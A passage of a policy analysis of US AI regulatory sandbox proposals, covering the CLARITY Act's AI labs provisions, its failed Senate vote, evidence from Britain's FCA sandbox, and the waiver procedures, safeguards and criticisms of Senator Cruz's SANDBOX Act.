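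Opponents emphasized that gap. In a letter dated 31 July 2026, 78 groups asked Senate leaders to drop the labs, as JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act* (2026) reported in August. The letter, posted by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform (2026), points out that financial firms already use AI for customer service, lending, trading and risk management within existing law. It warns that borrowers would bear the harm from discrimination in lending, wrongly frozen accounts and chatbots that mislead customers, while banks kept the profits.

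The letter overstates the proposal in places. It predicts "full waivers of civil rights, consumer, and investor protection laws", but firms could ask only for relief from regulations. They also could not use a lab to avoid the SEC's investor protection rules, because the July text had removed the SEC nine days earlier. But the groups are right that the threshold for approval is low. Waiving a regulation can also remove much of a broad statute's practical protection, because agencies usually write the detailed duties that make the statute enforceable.

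CDT's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) describes a second letter, sent in September, as a joint effort with the AI Now Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups, aimed at the coming vote. In its own statement, which is more precise than the July letter, the ACLU objects that firms could seek a waiver of any financial regulator's regulations, including those on privacy, security and civil rights. Jina John, the ACLU's senior policy counsel on AI, said that companies already have "plenty of freedom to do basic research on AI" but should not use the public as "guinea pigs" (ACLU, 2026).

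### The vote of 15 September

Republican senators published a revised 630-page text of the Clarity Act on 10 September, according to The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026). Five days later, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing the bill, which needed 60 votes. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reported that all Democrats and four Republicans opposed it.

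The explanations for the bill's defeat are about crypto. In NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), opponents call the rules too lenient and object to giving most of the oversight to the CFTC, a much smaller agency than the SEC. The Shadow SEC (2026), a group of academics who comment on securities policy, also attacked the bill's ethics provisions, which it thought would approve past deals by the Trump family. The section on AI labs may have lost the bill some goodwill, but there is no evidence that it decided the result. Two Democrats had sponsored the original labs bill, which makes it harder to attribute their party's opposition to that section.

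The bill had not become law by 28 October, and ethics rules remained a central dispute, according to the identity-verification company Sumsub (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse along with S. 2528 and H.R. 4801, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

### Evidence from Britain

Britain has the longest record of testing financial products this way. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a sandbox in 2016, admitted firms in groups until 2021, and has since let them apply at any time. The FCA can offer firms guidance, a restricted licence, or a waiver of some of its own rules, and expects each test to include safeguards for customers.

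The best-known study of the results is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* by the economists Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche. It compares firms that entered the sandbox with similar firms that did not, and early entrants with later ones. Entrants raised about 15% more capital after joining, and their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50%. They were also more likely to survive.

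The second comparison matters because the FCA picks promising firms, which might have attracted investors anyway. Later entrants passed the same selection, so they are a fairer benchmark than firms that never got in. Some bias could remain if the firms closest to success applied first. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that a sandbox helps young companies raise money, perhaps because investors treat admission as a sign of quality or expect fewer problems with the regulator.

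Like most of the studies Allen reviewed, it does not show whether customers were better off. A lender can raise more capital and stay in business while charging some borrowers too much. To measure harm, researchers would need data on complaints, losses and refusals among both the sandbox firms' customers and comparable customers elsewhere. The result also may not apply to the American labs, since a large bank does not need a regulator's approval to find investors. The firms in the study entered the sandbox before generative AI came into commercial use, so their experience reveals little about how such systems fail.

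A single AI test might miss serious harm even if its data are good. Suppose 2,000 people apply to the online lender, 200 of them from a minority group, and the model approves 60% of majority applicants but only 55% of equally creditworthy minority applicants. With so few minority applicants, the margin of error on that five-point gap is about seven points, so the CFPB could not distinguish the gap from chance. A larger test would detect the gap more reliably, but it would also expose more people to the model before anyone knew whether it discriminated.

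## The SANDBOX Act and waivers of federal rules

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) on 10 September 2025. The bill would reach much further than the FDA's pilots or the AI Innovation Labs bill. Firms could ask for waivers of almost any federal regulation that gets in the way of an AI product, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) could grant a waiver over the objections of the agency that enforces the rule.

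Cruz presents the bill as carrying out the Action Plan. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, describes the sandbox as a policy that the plan endorsed. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, told Cruz at a hearing that day that he would support the approach, as Hendrix and Lennett (2025) reported in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*. But the plan relied on regulators to enable the tests, whereas the bill would let OSTP overrule the regulators.

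The bill does not appear to have had a committee vote by December 2026. The *SANDBOX Act* page on PolicySoup, a bill tracker, lists the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee as the last action, even though Cruz chairs that committee. The committee did advance bills on chatbots and AI toys in 2026, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Like the labs bill, S. 2750 will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

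A new version of the SANDBOX Act would face a different political climate. The Associated Press reported in November that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up AI guardrails quickly in the next Congress (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that strict rules would still have to survive a presidential veto.

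### The rules that firms want relaxed

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) has already asked the public to identify federal statutes, regulations, guidance and procedures that unnecessarily hinder AI. Its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was published on 26 September 2025, with replies due by 27 October. The law firm Wiley, in *Advancing AI Action Plan, OSTP Seeks Comment on Regulatory Barriers* (2025), described the request as part of OSTP's work under the plan. The request did not waive any rule or set up a sandbox.

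*OSTP Seeks Input on Regulatory Reform to Support AI Innovation*, from the engineering society ASME, lists the barriers that interested OSTP. These include rules that assume human supervision, explicitly limit AI or rest on legal concepts that do not fit it. OSTP also asked about unclear rules and agencies that lack capacity or trained staff, problems that waivers would do little to solve.

*Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) describes several of the replies. The Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refuse credit, because some AI models are hard to interpret. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, asked the Federal Reserve to ensure that its 2011 guidance on managing the risks of quantitative models does not apply to generative AI. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed to transport rules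 that assume a human operator. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative campaign group, complained more generally that rules that predate modern AI delay tools that could improve government services.

The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) could provide only part of this relief, because its waivers would cover agencies' rules and guidance, including rules that Congress ordered them to write, but not statutes. Lenders would still have to give reasons for refusing credit, as they would under the labs bill. The mole app from the first section would still need the FDA's review, because a statute requires it, but the developer could seek relief from the FDA's regulations on how to apply.

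Several critics have missed that firms could seek waivers of regulations but not of statutes. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of unions, consumer groups and environmental groups, wrote to congressional leaders that the bill could arguably apply to "any law or regulation". The American Prospect's *Ted Cruz Attempts to Exempt Big Tech From the Law* (2025) suggests that firms could obtain waivers of the Clean Air Act and of the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination. Firms could seek waivers only of the regulations under those laws, though these regulations contain many of the specific limits on pollution.

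### One application from start to finish

Suppose a company runs driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. A federal rule requires the driver of a truck stopped on the road to set out warning devices, such as reflective triangles, within ten minutes. These trucks have no driver, so the company wants to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

In its application, the company must name the rule, explain why it needs the waiver and describe the foreseeable risks and how it will reduce them. It must also explain why the benefits outweigh those risks. A benefit to consumers is one option, but the company could instead cite new jobs, AI innovation or its own efficiency. If it files a complete application on 1 March 2028 and the trucking regulator refuses it, the latest dates are as follows:

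| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2028 | OSTP sends the application to the regulator (14 days) |
| 13 June | The regulator decides (90 days) or asks for more time |
| 13 July | The regulator refuses after one extension (30 days) |
| 30 September | OSTP overrules the refusal, on an appeal that the company filed on 1 August (60 days) |
| 14 November | OSTP gives the company a written agreement, which it signs the same day (45 days) |
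| November 2030 | The waiver ends, unless OSTP renews it |
| November 2038 | The fourth and last two-year renewal ends |

The company could therefore operate without the rule for ten years. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation gives the maximum as twelve years, but that is the lifespan of the whole programme.

If the regulator misses its deadline, OSTP must presume that it does not object and "may proceed" with the application. OSTP could still stop the application, so this is slightly weaker than the automatic grant described by Public Citizen, a consumer group, and weaker than the default approval in the labs bill. The bill also calls for the agency's head to be a party to the written agreement, but does not settle what happens if the head refuses to sign.

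The regulator can also recommend changes to the application. For example, it might accept the flashing lights if a remote operator alerts the police. The company then has 60 days to revise its application, and the regulator has up to 60 days to review it again.

On appeal, OSTP would decide whether the company has "sufficiently" addressed the regulator's concerns and explain its decision in writing. Under existing law, the trucking regulator can already exempt a company from its rules, but only if safety is likely to be at least as good as under the rule. OSTP would not have to meet that standard.

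OSTP's director could also apply for a waiver, arguing that it would advance AI in the United States. If an agency refused, the director would write a statement answering its objections and then decide whether that statement was sufficient. If the director's application succeeded, OSTP would have to publish the waiver, and any firm could apply to use it. The bill provides for this publication only when the director was the applicant, although The American Prospect's article says it follows every waiver.

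### From waiver to repeal

Each May, OSTP would send Congress a "special message" listing the rules it had waived, how often it had waived them, and which rules it wanted Congress to amend or repeal. The bill ties these recommendations to whether firms had operated safely without the rules, but it also asks for a list of rules that the director would repeal "for any reason".

Any member of Congress could then introduce a resolution to make the changes. Committees would have ten legislative days to consider it, after which it could advance without their action. Kraus notes that simple majorities in both chambers would be enough, because opponents in the Senate could not use a filibuster to demand 60 votes. The Congressional Review Act already lets Congress overturn recent rules this way, but the new procedure would also cover old rules and allow precise amendments.

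In the trucking example, Congress could amend the rule to allow flashing lights on driverless trucks. It could also repeal the rule for all trucks, including those with human drivers, which the test did not include. Kraus thinks the bill may be mistaken in not encouraging Congress to modify rules rather than revoke them.

### The safeguards and their limits

A firm with a waiver would have to:

- follow the steps to reduce risks set out in its written agreement
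- notify OSTP and the relevant agency within 72 hours of an incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage or involves an unfair or deceptive practice
- tell consumers, on a website or by similar public means, that the product is under test, may not work as intended and may expose them to certain risks
- report to OSTP near the start, middle and end of the waiver on the number of consumers, new risks, incidents and benefits
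- keep its records and show them to OSTP on request

Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or to ask a court to order a remedy. The coalition is therefore wrong to say in its letter that the bill would exempt companies from responsibility for the harm they cause and that the website notice is the only consumer protection. Cruz also overstated his case when he told the hearing that people using AI would "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else", because a firm with a waiver would be free from civil and criminal enforcement of the rule that other firms must follow.

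J.B. Branch of Public Citizen predicted in the American Prospect that firms would claim a federal waiver also frees them from state law. The bill's text gives that argument little support. *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*, from IAPP, observed that the bill does not mention preemption of state AI laws, and the bill leaves in force any law that a waiver does not cover.

OSTP could revoke a waiver if the firm broke its agreement and did not correct the breach within 30 days, or longer if OSTP allowed it. The bill does not let OSTP revoke a waiver just because the product proved dangerous. If drivers kept hitting the stopped trucks even though every light worked, OSTP might have no ground to revoke the waiver before the two years were up, unless the agreement covered the problem.

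The renewal rules would also favour the firm. OSTP "shall grant" renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the firm is in breach of its agreement and cannot correct the breach. A series of crashes might count as a material change, but the firm would not have to show that the flashing lights had worked well. The trucking regulator would have no vote. The firm's final report is due only 30 days before the waiver expires, which leaves OSTP little time to study it.

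The bill defines a risk of economic damage as one likely to cause "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". This would cover a kitchen fire started by an AI appliance, but not the money borrowers lose when a lending model overcharges them. An agency could object to some causes of financial loss as unfair or deceptive practices, but not every costly error is one. Apart from these practices, agencies would weigh a plan's benefits only against economic damage and harm to health or safety, so loss of privacy and discrimination have no clear place in the assessment.

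Firms would not have to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. This protection is normal, but it fits poorly with the Action Plan's condition of open sharing. The trucking company could treat its near-miss records as confidential, and other operators would then learn nothing from them. OSTP's annual report to Congress would be more informative than the anonymous summaries in the labs bill, because it would name each firm, describe any harm to the public and include all materials related to the programme.

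### Arguments for and against the bill

Cruz's main argument is competition with China. He warns that a Chinese victory in AI could lead to a world order "built on surveillance and coercion". Kraus replies that additional rules can also help the United States compete, and cites a proposal to require location tracking in advanced chips so that officials can enforce export controls. The SANDBOX Act might weaken those controls. The law firm Steptoe writes in *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI* that the act could authorise waivers of export rules for AI hardware and software. National security is not among the risks that agencies must weigh under the bill.

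The argument about outdated rules is stronger. In *Putting Our AI Regulations to the Test*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Loesel (2025) says that developers still work under rules designed for static software. R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* supports sandboxes as a way to find creative changes in policy. Both papers come from think tanks, while the endorsements collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS* include praise from a technology company, Meta, and a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council.

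As Kraus argues, self-driving vehicles probably need new standards rather than none, although a rule about warning triangles makes little sense for a truck with nobody in it. It is unclear how much existing rules slow AI down. Kraus cites a survey commissioned by a trade association in which 44% of US developers said regulation had delayed their AI products, compared with 59% of small European firms. The figures do not show whether those delays prevented any harm.

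Many critics fear favouritism. Goodwin, policy director at the Center for Progressive Reform, argues in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that relief for individual firms invites corruption, since a company might donate to a president's library fund in the hope of a waiver. He also cites the Trump administration's tariff exemption for Pfizer, which in return agreed to lower some drug prices for state Medicaid programmes. The free-market National Taxpayers Union Foundation supports sandboxes in principle but objects that this bill lacks clear selection criteria and would give the chosen firms an advantage over competitors that must still obey the waived rules.

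Cruz's best answer is the waivers that OSTP's director could request, because any firm could apply to use them on published terms. But a waiver open to every firm is less like a test. The bill sets no limit on the number of firms or customers, so a popular waiver could come close to repealing a rule without a vote in Congress.

OSTP's power over other agencies is the bill's most unusual feature. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 report from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation." Goodwin notes that Congress has long let agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency grant waivers, usually with some transparency and a chance for the public to comment. Under those laws the agency's head decides, but under Cruz's bill a White House office could overrule the head of almost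 any agency, including independent ones such as the SEC.

A central office could spare a firm from applying separately to several regulators, and it could challenge an agency that defended an old rule out of habit. Only the second benefit requires the power to overrule agencies, but the National Taxpayers Union Foundation points out that OSTP has neither enforcement powers nor the regulators' expertise in their sectors. The foundation would prefer separate sandboxes, such as one for medical devices run by the FDA.

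The coalition also complains that applicants, rather than regulators, would drive the assessment of risks. This is only partly fair, because makers of drugs and medical devices already produce most of the evidence that the FDA reviews, and under the bill each agency would draw up its own list of foreseeable risks. The bigger problem is that an agency must justify a refusal by explaining how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and why changes or a partial approval would not be enough. For a new product, nobody may know the likelihood, which is a reason for caution but hard to use as grounds for refusal. The agency must seek advice from the private sector and technical experts, but it need not consult the people at risk.

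The American Prospect's article warns that companies could file thousands of applications with agencies that have recently lost staff, and that OSTP could then treat any left unanswered by the deadline as unopposed. The bill does not cap applications or provide money to review them. Without deadlines, though, an agency could block a waiver by never replying. Congress could keep the deadlines and still protect the public by treating an agency's silence as a refusal that the company can appeal.

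Supporters expect the results to improve regulation, but the bill's statement of purpose mentions only AI development, economic opportunities, jobs and innovation. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation argues that the bill has no good way to turn lessons into better rules, since an annual message to Congress is too slow and political. Firms would also send their regular reports to OSTP rather than to the agency that wrote the rule.

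Even good reports could mislead if serious accidents are rare. Suppose the flashing lights lead to a crash in one of every 500 roadside stops, and the company's trucks make 300 such stops in two years. The chance of no crash in that time is 55%. OSTP could then tell Congress that the trucks had operated safely without the rule, and recommend its repeal.
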